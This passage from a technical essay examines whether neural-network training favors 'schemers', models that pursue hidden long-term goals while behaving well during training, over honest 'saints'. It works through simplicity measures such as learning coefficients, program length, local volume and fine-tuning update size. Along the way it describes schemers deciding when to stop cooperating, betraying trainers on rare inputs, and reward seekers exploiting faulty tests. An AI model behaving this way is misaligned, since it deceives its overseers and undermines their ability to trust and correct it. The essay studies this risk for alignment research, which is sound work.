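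In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study when the parts of an ordinary program separate by allowing random errors in each entry of its code. For each input x, let s_i(x) be the number of ways a single error in entry i can spoil the output. The curvature of their loss that involves both entry i and entry j is proportional to the average of s_i(x)s_j(x) over all inputs. This average is zero if the output never depends on both entries for the same input, so code that handles different inputs by independent routes falls into separate blocks. However, they claim that in typical programs the effects of different entries are highly correlated.

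Goals and world models are likely to be correlated in this way. A network needs both of them to choose almost any action, so a fault in either will spoil many of the same outputs.

### A goal weight times a concept weight

Two weights are enough to show the problem. Let c be how strongly a network's internal signal for gold responds to gold, and let g be how strongly this signal pushes the network to act. The network's attraction to gold is gc. If the correct attraction is 1, we can take the loss to be

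L = (gc − 1)²,

which is twice the loss of the two-weight network in the earlier sections. Suppose training ends at g = 1 and c = 1.

If we freeze c at 1 to score the goal alone, the loss becomes (g − 1)², so λ is ½. Freezing g instead gives the concept a λ of ½ too, and the two scores add up to 1. But when both weights can move, we can replace g with the coordinate s = gc − 1, which is a smooth change near this point. The loss is then s², which doesn't depend on c, so the λ of the pair is only ½. A stronger concept can make up for a weaker goal, so the data determine only the product gc, and adding the separate scores counts it twice.

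Lin works through a statistical model with the same structure. Someone tosses a fair coin with probability t and otherwise tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ω, and we observe only how often heads comes up. Unless that frequency is exactly one half, the values of t and ω that fit the data lie on a curve along which (ω − ½)(1 − t) is constant, and a similar substitution reduces the problem to one variable.

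Adding the parts can also give too low a total. Suppose the correct attraction is zero and both weights, g and c, end at zero. With c frozen at zero, g has no effect on the loss, so its λ is zero. The same is true of c with g frozen at zero. The two λs therefore add up to zero, but when both weights can vary, the loss is g²c² and λ is ½ by the product rule.

| Loss, and where training ends | λ of concept, goal frozen | λ of goal, concept frozen | Sum of parts | λ of the pair |
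|---|---|---|---|---|
| (gc − 1)² at g = 1, c = 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| g²c² at g = 0, c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| (c − 1)² + g⁴ at g = 0, c = 1 | ½ | ¼ | ¾ | ¾ |

These errors can reverse a ranking. A saint and a schemer trained in the same way have the same loss function, but its shape may differ around each. Suppose it matches the first row around the saint and the last row around the schemer. Their concepts have equal scores, but the schemer's goal scores ¼ and the saint's ½, so Hubinger's subtraction would make the schemer simpler by ¼. The schemer's network is actually more complex by ¼, because changes to its goal and changes to its concept can't offset each other.

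Conditioning solved the problem of overlap for program length, and one can try it here by scoring the concept while letting the goal adjust to it, then freezing the concept and scoring the goal. This works in the first row. The concept scores zero, since some value of g makes up for any c near 1, and the goal then scores ½, which gives the right total. But in the second row both steps give zero, while the pair has a λ of ½. So λ has no general chain rule of this form.

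The parts do add up in models whose weights the data fully determine. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) restates a theorem of Watanabe's that λ in such models is half the number of weights. Freezing all but k weights leaves a smaller model of the same kind with a λ of k/2, so the parts always sum to the whole. The score then only counts parameters. The data don't fully determine the weights of large neural networks, which is why λ is used instead of a parameter count.

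### Scoring the parts of a real network

Even if the scores aren't additive, researchers can still use them to compare components. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) compares attention heads this way. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one place in a text to another. The researchers trained small transformers, with two layers of eight heads each, to predict the next piece of a text. For each head, they estimated λ at many points in training, letting the sampler move only that head's weights.

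Heads that did similar jobs had similar curves. A clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into the same types that the researchers had found by studying what the heads did. The two induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, ended with lower scores than heads that had memorized common phrases. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more phrases tended to score higher. These results fit the intuition that a short rule is simpler than a long list.

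The scores also depend on the data. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same λ on ordinary text, but one had a much higher λ on computer code. When the researchers disabled that head, the predictions that worsened most were often ones involving punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues couldn't guarantee that their values were accurate, but they had reason to think the order was right. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues have since shown, on much smaller networks, that the usual estimator can get the order wrong too. Wang and colleagues also couldn't sort the heads confidently from their final scores alone. They needed the whole curves over training, so anyone comparing two finished networks this way would also need copies of each saved throughout its training.

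They found that partway through training, some first-layer heads stopped storing simple phrases and began passing information to second-layer heads. One second-layer head, which matches closing brackets to opening ones, came to need this information when the brackets were nested. If that head is scored with the first layer frozen, the score leaves out the complexity of the first-layer heads it depends on. The same problem would arise for a goal that relies on a concept elsewhere in the network.

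More recent work looks for the natural parts of a network instead of starting from heads or layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest description of its behavior, per data point, over the training data. Each component has a value for every weight in the network, and these values must add up to the network's weights. Each component should be simple, and reproducing the network's output on any given input should take as few components as possible. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the original method encourages simplicity by pushing the components' matrices towards low rank. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns normally takes a million numbers to write down, but a rank-one matrix of that size takes only 2,000 because it is the product of a column and a row.

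If one of these components carried a goal, the count of its numbers would be the goal's share of the total description, and these shares add up by definition. But the components' effects don't add up. For example, we can split the weights g = 1 and c = 1 into one component with g = 1 and c = 0 and another with g = 0 and c = 1. The two components sum to the full network, but each alone produces zero attraction to gold. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which extends this approach to language models, notes that a short description of the parameters a network uses on an input is not the same as a short description of its computation, and that low rank is only one possible proxy for computational simplicity.

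### Scheming outside the goal slot

So far the saint and the schemer have differed only in their goals. Carlsmith doubts that this is realistic, especially if the models' goal-directedness is "messy," with no clean division between a general planner and a slot that holds the goal. A schemer has to work out that earning reward serves its plans and decide when to stop cooperating. If this reasoning takes parameters of its own, they belong in the comparison. By the chain rule, the full difference in complexity between a schemer and a saint is the sum of

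- the difference between their world models
- the difference between their optimization procedures, given the world models
- the difference between their goals, given both of these

plus an error of bounded size. Hubinger assumes that the first two differences are zero. But if a schemer's goal saves at most 50 bits, then 51 bits of extra machinery for scheming are enough to make the schemer the more complex model. The cheaper pointers are, the more depends on Hubinger's assumption.

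A listener at the talk raised this objection, and Hubinger answered that a schemer needs more computation but isn't more complex. Its weights contain a general ability to find ways of achieving things, and the model uses this ability each time to conclude that it should do what its trainers want. The weights don't have to contain that conclusion, which exists only in the activations, the temporary signals that the network computes for each input.

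That answer is good if complexity means program length and the planner is general enough to scheme without anything added for the purpose. It is weaker if complexity means the number of parameters used, because extra reasoning steps in a feedforward network take up extra layers. A model that writes out its reasoning avoids much of this increase, because it reuses the same weights for every word.

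In a truly messy network, there may be no separate goal whose conditional complexity one could ask about. Program length still allows a comparison. Let x be the schemer's whole network and y the saint's. Applying the chain rule to the pair in both orders gives

K(x) − K(y) = K(x | y*) − K(y | x*) + O(1).

The right-hand side is the number of bits it takes to turn the saint into the schemer, minus the number it takes to turn the schemer into the saint. Whatever the two networks share adds nothing to either number, and nobody has to decide which parts are goals. Any extra reasoning that scheming requires counts automatically. But nobody can compute these two lengths. The obvious estimate, a compressed list of the differences between the two sets of weights, is useless because it is equally long in both directions and would imply that every schemer is exactly as simple as every saint.

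## Is a goal with a lower complexity score more likely to come out of training?

Suppose somebody could compute those two lengths and found that the schemer's network was 50 bits simpler than the saint's. This would matter only if the measure were grounded, meaning that training tended to produce the networks it scores as simpler.

### Simplicity as another word for probability

The easy way to ground a simplicity measure is to define simplicity as high prior probability, which Carlsmith calls "trivial simplicity." In his example, one resident of a town is a murderer. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes several. Someone might call the first hypothesis simpler and mean only that it is more probable. Occam's razor instead uses a notion of simplicity defined without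 reference to probability, so its claim that simpler hypotheses are more probable could be false.

With trivial simplicity, the argument for expecting schemers becomes circular, because we would have to know that training favors schemers before we could call them simple. Carlsmith suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple mean that the set of such goals is easy to land in, just as a gas is more likely to spread through a box than to gather in one corner. That is a claim about the size of the set, so it amounts to the counting argument.

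An intermediate option is to define the score as the probability of getting a function from random starting weights. This leaves open whether trained networks follow that distribution. Someone who prefers an independent score, such as program length, has to show that it predicts which functions random weights produce, and that gradient descent finds each function that fits the data about as often as random sampling would.

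### Why a simple map favors simple outputs

When a universal machine reads random bits, the probability that it prints x is within a constant factor of 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Leonid Levin proved this coding theorem in 1974. A neural network isn't a universal machine, but *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) explains that half of the theorem carries over.

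The analysis covers any computable map from inputs to outputs. For a network, the input is a setting of the weights, and the output x is the function those weights compute, written as a table of answers. P(x) is the share of inputs that produce x.

1. A short program that has the map can run through all the inputs and list every output with its probability. (Computers store weights with finitely many digits, so the list is finite, though far too long to compute in practice.)
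2. From this list the program can build a code in which each output has a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) + 1 bits.
3. The codeword and the short program together describe x, so K(x | map) is at most log₂(1/P(x)) plus a constant.

Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map) + O(1)).

If one in every 1,024 weight settings produces a given output, that output can be described in about 11 bits plus a constant, so a complex output can't be common.

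Carlsmith worries that this result is vacuous because "simple" would again just mean "probable." The proof works for any distribution, since the outputs a distribution favors always have short codewords in a code built from that distribution.

He is right about the formula as it stands, since K(x | map) is the complexity of x for someone who already has the map. But Dingle and colleagues also require that the map take far fewer bits to describe than a typical output. Having the map then shortens the description of x very little, so K(x | map) is close to K(x), which doesn't depend on the map.

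They also built a map that breaks this condition. It multiplies a 32-bit input by a 32-by-32 matrix, filled at random with 1 and −1, and turns each entry of the result into a 0 or a 1. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to specify, while the output has only 32. The map is heavily biased, with fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounting for more than half of the inputs, but an output's probability had no correlation with its complexity. When the researchers instead built the matrix by repeatedly shifting one simple row, simple outputs became more probable.

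A network with random weights meets the condition, because a page of code can specify its architecture and starting distribution however many weights it has. A pretrained network doesn't, because it has billions of learned weights. Even for a random network, the bound is loose by about the length of that code, which is thousands of bits, so we can't use it to tell which of two functions is more probable when their complexities differ by 50 bits.

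### Tests with Lempel-Ziv complexity

Nobody can compute K(x), so the experiments use stand-ins. The most common is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns that a compression algorithm needs to build up a string. Dingle and colleagues put this measure, written K̃, into the bound and allowed two constants that depend on the map but not on the output:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

The formula held well in tests on RNA folding, a model of daily biological rhythms, a financial trading model and a model of plant growth. In each, most random inputs gave outputs whose probability was close to the formula's limit. This success wasn't guaranteed, because Lempel-Ziv complexity is calculated without any information about the map, and Carlsmith finds such results more substantive than the theorem. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists protein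 structures and deep neural networks among the systems in which researchers have since found the same pattern.

The constant a sets how quickly the limit on probability falls as complexity rises. It was 0.32 for RNA and 0.31 for the biological rhythm. At 0.32, a 50-bit difference in complexity changes the limit by a factor of 2^16, or about 65,000. If a were 1, the factor would be about 10^15. No one has measured a for goals. The formula also gives only an upper limit. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) points out that many outputs have probabilities far below that limit, so a very simple goal could still hardly ever arise.

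### Gradient descent as random sampling

Evidence from 2020 suggested that gradient descent finds functions in nearly the same proportions as random weights would give. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones. They stopped when it made no errors, recorded its answers on 100 new images, and repeated this a million times from different starting weights. They treated each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers as a function, and the share of runs that ended at a function as the probability that SGD finds it.

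They compared this with the Bayesian probability, which is the chance that random weights compute the function, given that those weights fit all the training images. Sampling random weights until some fit 10,000 images would take too long, so they estimated the probability with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the total in both, and the two probabilities for each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both sets accounted for 99.96% of the Bayesian probability and 97.70% of the SGD probability.

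The other 2.30%, about 23,000 training runs, ended at functions that never appeared in a million Bayesian samples. That hardly matters for explaining average accuracy, the experiment's purpose, but it does matter for judging whether one training run in forty might produce a schemer. The method also can't detect functions with a probability far below one in a million, so it doesn't show whether SGD and random sampling agree about rare ones.

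### A built-in Occam's razor

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the simplicity bias. Their networks took seven bits as input and gave one bit as output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a table of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 possible functions. The researchers drew random starting weights 100 million times and found that a function's probability fell exponentially with its Lempel-Ziv complexity. It fell steeply when the weights had a standard deviation of 1 and more gently when the standard deviation was 8.

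They then trained both kinds of network on half of a table and tested them on the other half. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the table was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The size of the starting weights can also affect the path of training, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the prior made the difference. But the researchers also multiplied the prior by the chance that a function fits the training examples. This calculation used no information about gradient descent, yet its result closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found. This is good evidence that, in small networks, an independent complexity score predicts the prior and the prior predicts the outcome of training.

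The experiment also shows that the number of functions at each level of complexity matters. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. In the networks with the stronger bias, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability, which canceled this growth and made all levels of complexity about equally likely. In the other networks, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but a random draw was far more likely to give a complex function because there were so many more of them.

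The number of goals in a class also affects its probability, which weakens Hubinger's use of the simplest member to represent the whole class. If every extra bit halves the probability, one goal of 20 bits has a weight of 2^−20, the same as 1,024 goals of 30 bits combined. Almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming, so the simplest one may account for very little of the schemers' total. Schemers would then be more probable than their simplest goal suggests, but that conclusion would depend on the counting argument because it comes from the number of goals.

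Mingard and colleagues don't expect the prior to explain everything about large models. They think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the optimizer adds.

### Evidence that the optimizer matters

A more direct test, called Guess and Check, is to draw random weights until a network fits the training data. According to the volume hypothesis, among weights that fit the data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that don't, so Guess and Check should generalize about as well as gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it does. But in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein found that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did better, and that widening the network helped SGD but not Guess and Check. The method is practical only for tiny training sets, because a function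 that answers at random fits n yes-or-no examples with a probability of 2^−n. With 32 examples, that means about four billion guesses.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Guess and Check on matrix factorization, in which a network made of several matrices multiplied together has to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple structure from a few measurements. It proves that as the network gets wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data, although gradient descent still generalizes. The reason is easiest to see without nonlinearities, where each entry of a very wide random product is a sum of many small independent terms. The entries therefore behave like independent random numbers, and measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. Guess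 and Check improves as the network gets deeper, and with the right normalization it approaches perfect generalization.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that earlier experiments conflicted because they used different amounts of data. They studied image classifiers in which every weight is either 1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. To estimate how many of these networks reach each level of accuracy, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from levels it has already visited often. Random sampling would find the typical network that fits all the training images. They measured test accuracy for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights.

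| Training images | Digits, random sampling | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random sampling | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank as the training set grew, though not in every case. For a deeper network trained on digits, it rose from 8.3 percentage points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that random sampling often matched or beat gradient descent on much larger training sets.

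This pattern makes it harder to predict goals from the prior. Random sampling and gradient descent agree more closely as the training data rule out more functions. But if a saint and a schemer behave alike in training, more data can't rule out either one, so the choice between them always resembles the case with 30 images, where the optimizer's own bias made the largest difference. This extrapolates a long way from small image classifiers, but it suggests that the close agreement found in 2020, on a task with 10,000 training images, may not hold for goals.

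### Local volume

Some researchers score a network by how likely random weights are to land near it, instead of using program length or compression. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, calls this probability the network's local volume. The network's complexity in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of its local volume, so a smaller volume means a more complex network.

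Weights count as "near" the trained weights if a straight line from the trained weights reaches them before the network's behavior has changed by a fixed amount. Together, these points form a star-shaped region. Scherlis and Belrose measure the change in behavior by the KL divergence between the original and altered networks' outputs, averaged over a sample of inputs, and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats. At that cutoff, an observer would need to see about 460 of the original network's outputs before the odds favored the original over the altered network by 100 to 1.

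The average divergence between two networks can be small even when they differ sharply on rare inputs. If they differ by 10 nats on one input in 10,000 and agree on the rest, the average is 0.001 nats. A saint and a schemer that betrays its trainers only on very rare inputs could therefore lie in the same region.

The star shape makes the region measurable. If r(u) is the distance to the edge in direction u, and n is the number of weights, then

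volume = (volume of a ball of radius 1) × (average of r(u)^n over all directions).

A computer can pick random directions, find each r(u) by trial and error, and take the average. This formula gives ordinary volume. That volume can be infinite, for example when a weight is attached to a pixel that is blank in every image. To avoid this, Scherlis and Belrose weight each point by its density in the starting distribution.

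### Why the naive estimate is too small

The average over randomly chosen directions is correct in expectation, but in practice it is almost always far too small, by millions of orders of magnitude in large networks. Each direction contributes in proportion to its length raised to the power n, the number of weights. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction 1% longer than another contributes about 10^14,700 times as much, so nearly all of the volume comes from rare long directions that a random sample misses.

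An ellipsoid shows the size of the error. Suppose half of its axes have length 1 and the other half length 10. Its true volume is that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of the axes, about 3.16. But a random direction in many dimensions is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones stop it early, at a distance of about 1.41. With 4,810 weights, the typical estimate is too small by a factor of

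(3.16 / 1.41)^4,810 ≈ 10^1,690.

Taking a few thousand more samples wouldn't help, because nearly all of them would fall short by a similar amount.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by choosing directions that lean towards the flatter axes and then correcting for that choice. To find the flatter axes, they can use the Adam optimizer's existing record of the typical size of each weight's slope. They can also compare versions of the method easily, because an estimate of this kind has at most one chance in 10^m of being too large by m orders of magnitude. The largest estimate is therefore almost certainly the closest to the truth.

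That rule works for one network but doesn't help much in comparing two, because each estimate is a lower limit on the volume and so an upper limit on the complexity. As with program length, comparing two upper limits doesn't show which network is simpler. A method of choosing directions might also suit one network better than the other, which is why Scherlis and Belrose always report the naive estimate as well.

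### What the three models showed

They tested the method on a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights from the ConvNeXt family, and Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. The probability of drawing a network in Pythia's region from its starting distribution came out at about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8),

that is, one in a number with 360 million zeros. The volume shrank as the language model trained, as one would expect if it was learning more and so needed a longer description.

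The researchers also trained a "poisoned" version of the image classifier to do well on the training images and badly on a separate set. It generalized worse than the normal version. Its local volume was also smaller, even when they measured behavior only on clean training images, on which the two networks were indistinguishable. Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates of local volume could eventually help detect backdoors or scheming.

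The result is encouraging because the score distinguished two networks that behaved alike on those images. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the normal one only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. An earlier comparison would have ranked them the other way round. Learning to get a set of images wrong also probably takes much more information than exchanging one goal for another.

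Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured volume using the training loss and found the same effect of poisoning, but they also found that networks with small volumes can generalize well. Networks trained on more correct data generalized better than networks trained on less, yet had smaller volumes, even when the researchers measured both volumes on the smaller dataset. In a network that learned modular arithmetic by grokking, the volume shrank steadily while the accuracy on new examples rose. Other researchers have found that networks become more compressible during grokking, so a network can look more complex by volume but simpler by compression. Han and colleagues saw relative flatness appear during grokking, which seems to conflict with the shrinking volume, though they used a different measure and different networks. Fan and colleagues used random directions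 without the correction described above, so their volume estimates are rough, but they argue that the differences in image tasks were much larger than the errors.

### Fifty bits in 1.2 billion

Each factor of ten is about 3.32 bits, so the estimate for Pythia 31M comes to

3.6 × 10^8 × 3.32 ≈ 1.2 billion bits.

This is more than the roughly 1 billion bits it would take to list every weight at 32 bits each. Either the estimated volume is much too small, or the starting distribution is a poor guide to where trained weights lie. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how accurate their estimates are.

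Carlsmith roughly estimated that a schemer's goal could save at most 50 bits, which is one part in 24 million of Pythia's total. Finding that difference by subtracting one local volume from another would be like finding the weight of a paper clip by weighing a 25-ton truck with and without it. In probability, 50 bits is 15 orders of magnitude, while the estimates from single random directions differ from one another by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. Presumably, the total would be far larger for a model with a trillion weights, and the 50 bits would stay the same.

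The cutoff can also affect the comparison. For Pythia, the volume changed roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, so halving the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.005 nats would add about 15 million bits. If both networks scaled in exactly the same way, this increase would cancel in a comparison. But if one of them had 100 more directions that affect its behavior, out of 31 million, each halving of the cutoff would shift the comparison by 50 bits.

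Other errors could cancel in the same way. If someone made the schemer by slightly altering the saint, both estimates might be wrong by nearly the same amount, and measuring both along the same directions would help. The remaining error would still have to be smaller than 50 bits, and nobody has shown that current methods can achieve this.

Even exact volumes would give only part of the answer. Scherlis and Belrose split the odds that training ends in region A rather than region B into two terms:

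log odds = log (volume of A / volume of B) + log (density of A / density of B).

"Density" here means how much more likely training is to end at a typical point of the region than the starting distribution was to draw it. The density term is zero at the start of training, and it would stay at zero for regions with the same training loss if gradient descent were a perfect Bayesian sampler. Scherlis and Belrose think that real training probably isn't like that. They also consider a weaker claim, that the volume term remains larger than the density term. That would be enough to make a schemer with a 50-bit advantage in volume the more likely result, but nobody has measured the density term for two goals. They suggest measuring the volume of the starting weights that lead to a given behavior, which would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces it. This measure would be very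 useful, and it would be trivial simplicity in its purest form.

### From simple functions to simple goals

The Lempel-Ziv experiments measure the complexity of a table of inputs and outputs, and a simple goal can produce a complex one. "Win at chess" is a short goal, but a table of the best move in every position would be enormous and have few patterns that a compressor could use. A schemer's table might be more complex than a saint's, because it has to include both the good behavior and the switch away from it. So even if training strongly favored simple functions, that wouldn't show that it favors simple goals.

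Carlsmith raises a further doubt, based on why the bias might exist. Gradient descent may favor simple functions, and work well partly for that reason, because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" that a model could get right by preferring simple ones. He compares a network that preferred simple goals anyway to a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still likes a simpler morality, out of a habit that works well in subjects where there are facts.

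The coding-theorem bound is a partial reply, since it applies before the network has seen any data and doesn't depend on what the world is like. But the strength of the bias toward simplicity varies, as it did in the networks with larger starting weights, and engineers keep the designs that do well on real data. Their choices could give networks a strong bias toward simple descriptions of the world without an equally strong bias toward simple goals.

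In the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which should raise the reward. This explanation doesn't rely on the prior. It could apply to goals as well as to knowledge, and it would give a direct reason to measure simplicity by parameter count. But the benefit depends on how many parameters the simpler goal frees. Freeing fifty parameters in a model with a trillion would be unlikely to change the reward noticeably.

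Carlsmith also argues that if training selected very strongly for simple goals and the path it took didn't matter, a schemer should end up with something close to the simplest possible long-term goal. If that were "maximize hydrogen", even a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. He doubts this would happen, and in most stories about schemers, their goals have some connection to their training, such as getting gold things forever.

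## Should the comparison start from random weights or from the pretrained model?

Local volume and the other measures tied to a prior mostly estimate how likely random weights are to produce a given network. But developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or with reinforcement learning. Much of what we would call the model's motivations takes shape during fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained weights. A goal that is simple to build from random weights may not be simple to add to a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

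### How the ranking can reverse

Let P be the pretrained model, and let A and B be two networks that fine-tuning might produce. Applying the chain rule for program length to A and P in both orders gives

K(A | P*) = K(A) + K(P | A*) − K(P) + O(1).

Subtracting the same equation for B gives

K(A | P*) − K(B | P*) = K(A) − K(B) + K(P | A*) − K(P | B*) + O(1).

The term K(P | A*) is the number of bits it takes to recover the pretrained model P from A, so it measures how much of P is missing from A. A network that is simpler than another when measured from scratch can be more complex when measured from P if it has lost more of P.

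Suppose A wants to maximize hydrogen and B is an honest assistant. Pretraining has given the model many habits of helpful, honest writers, which B keeps and A overwrites. With invented numbers, and a pretrained model of 1,000,000 bits:

| Bits needed to describe | A (hydrogen) | B (honest assistant) |
|---|---|---|
| the network from scratch | 1,002,000 | 1,003,000 |
| the pretrained model, given the network | 2,500 | 500 |
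| the network, given the pretrained model | 4,500 | 3,500 |

The hydrogen network is 1,000 bits simpler when measured from random weights, but 1,000 bits more complex when measured from the pretrained model. The restated form of invariance allows this, because it lets a score depend on the starting distribution. But "simpler" then has no definite meaning unless we specify that distribution.

The pretrained weights are the better start for predicting what fine-tuning will do. For a perfect Bayesian learner, the pretrained start would be the random-weight prior updated on the pretraining text, and updating it again on the fine-tuning data would give the same odds as updating the original prior on everything at once. But real fine-tuning starts from one network, not a distribution over networks, and it mostly stops rewarding the model for predicting the pretraining text.

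### Selection by behavior, plus everything else

Mallen and Shlegeris combine the starting point with the effects of training in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They describe an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. Training selects a pattern if the resulting actions increase that pattern's influence. In their example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for getting high grades from a second network. Higher reward leads to more influence once the agent is deployed. A motivation's fitness therefore depends on which actions it would produce and how those actions would affect that influence.

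In the simplest version of the model, reward seekers and schemers are both as fit as possible, and so is a well-tuned patchwork of narrow motivations. The motivation the developers intended usually is not, because rewards have flaws, and a model that declines to exploit a faulty test loses reward. Since several motivations tie for first place, the result depends on "implicit priors," a catch-all for influences other than selection by behavior:

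- Pretraining keeps a model close to its earlier behavior, partly because it never tries many of the tricks that reward would reinforce.
- Simplicity favors general motivations over patchworks.
- Counting favors schemers over reward seekers.
- Speed favors reward seekers over schemers, which have to reason their way from a distant goal to the reward. Narrow habits may be faster still.

These priors pull in different directions, and the post gives no common scale on which to add them up.

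Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish the simplicity of a goal alone from the simplicity of all the weights that pursue it. This distinction matters more when we start from a pretrained model. A pointer to "hydrogen" might be 10 bits shorter than a pointer to "honesty." But if a model that seeks hydrogen also needs 200 bits to override pretrained habits that an honest assistant can keep, its full configuration is 190 bits more complex despite its simpler goal.

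In a footnote, they say that enough selection eventually overrides the pretraining prior. That is plausible when pretraining favors behavior that earns less reward. But when two motivations earn the same reward, an advantage that one gained in pretraining may persist.

A 2026 follow-up to the post says that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of an AI's motivations. It also says that motivations will probably keep changing during deployment, especially if AIs gain better memory and ways to communicate with each other. A score computed at the end of training would then apply only to the motivations an AI has when deployment begins.

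### The smallest change that installs a behavior

One way to measure simplicity from the pretrained model is to find the smallest change that gives the model a new disposition. The distance the weights move is an obvious measure of the change's size, but rescaling neurons alters that distance, just as it alters the weight norm.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, counted adjustable numbers instead. They froze the pretrained weights θ0 and trained a short list z of d numbers, which a fixed random map M spreads over all the weights:

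θ = θ0 + Mz.

A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable parameters, d, that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only about 200 such parameters to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the task's description length relative to the pretrained model. Urdshals and colleagues caution that it is unclear how d relates to the effective dimension of the full model.

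The choice of map can change which of two tasks needs more numbers. With a plain random map, another model, BERT-Large, needed 2,493 numbers for the sentence task and 1,389 for a similar task about questions. When each layer also had its own adjustable scale, the model needed 1,037 for the sentence task and 1,200 for the question task.

Researchers now often use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze a weight matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + AB. The rank r is the number of columns in A. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures intrinsic dimension this way, counting 2 × L × d × r parameters for L adapted matrices in a model of width d. With 100 matrices and a width of 4,096, each step in rank adds 819,200 parameters, so the measure is far too coarse to detect a 50-bit difference between goals.

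Much smaller updates can work. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school math problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The smallest update that works therefore depends on the training method as well as the starting model. Still, fifty bits would be about a quarter of a 26-byte (208-bit) update, a far larger share than in an estimate of local volume.

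David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, provide direct evidence that rankings depend on the starting model. They compressed trained adapters and looked for the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement on held-out data. They compared three datasets on seven starting models. A dataset for tagging financial reports needed the fewest bits on six of them, but on Qwen2.5-7B a math dataset needed fewer. The math dataset took 0.41 bits per adapter value on that model and 1.03 on its close relative Qwen2.5-Math-7B. (These are scores for datasets, and nobody has published such scores for a saint's goal and a schemer's.)

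The file size also depends on the compression method. At about one bit per value, a method designed to minimize errors in the weights kept only 3% of the improvement, while a cruder method kept 86% despite slightly larger errors.

One could also skip the search for a minimum and take the rank of the update that training makes. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, shows that this reveals little. Counting all but the weakest directions put one update at 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% of random noise. Stable rank, which divides the update's total squared size by that of its strongest direction, put the same update 4.5 times below noise. But stable rank was nearly the same whether a model learned from real preference labels (0.053 of the maximum) or from labels of which half had been swapped at random (0.055), so it is unlikely to distinguish a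 saint from a schemer.

### Distance in behavior

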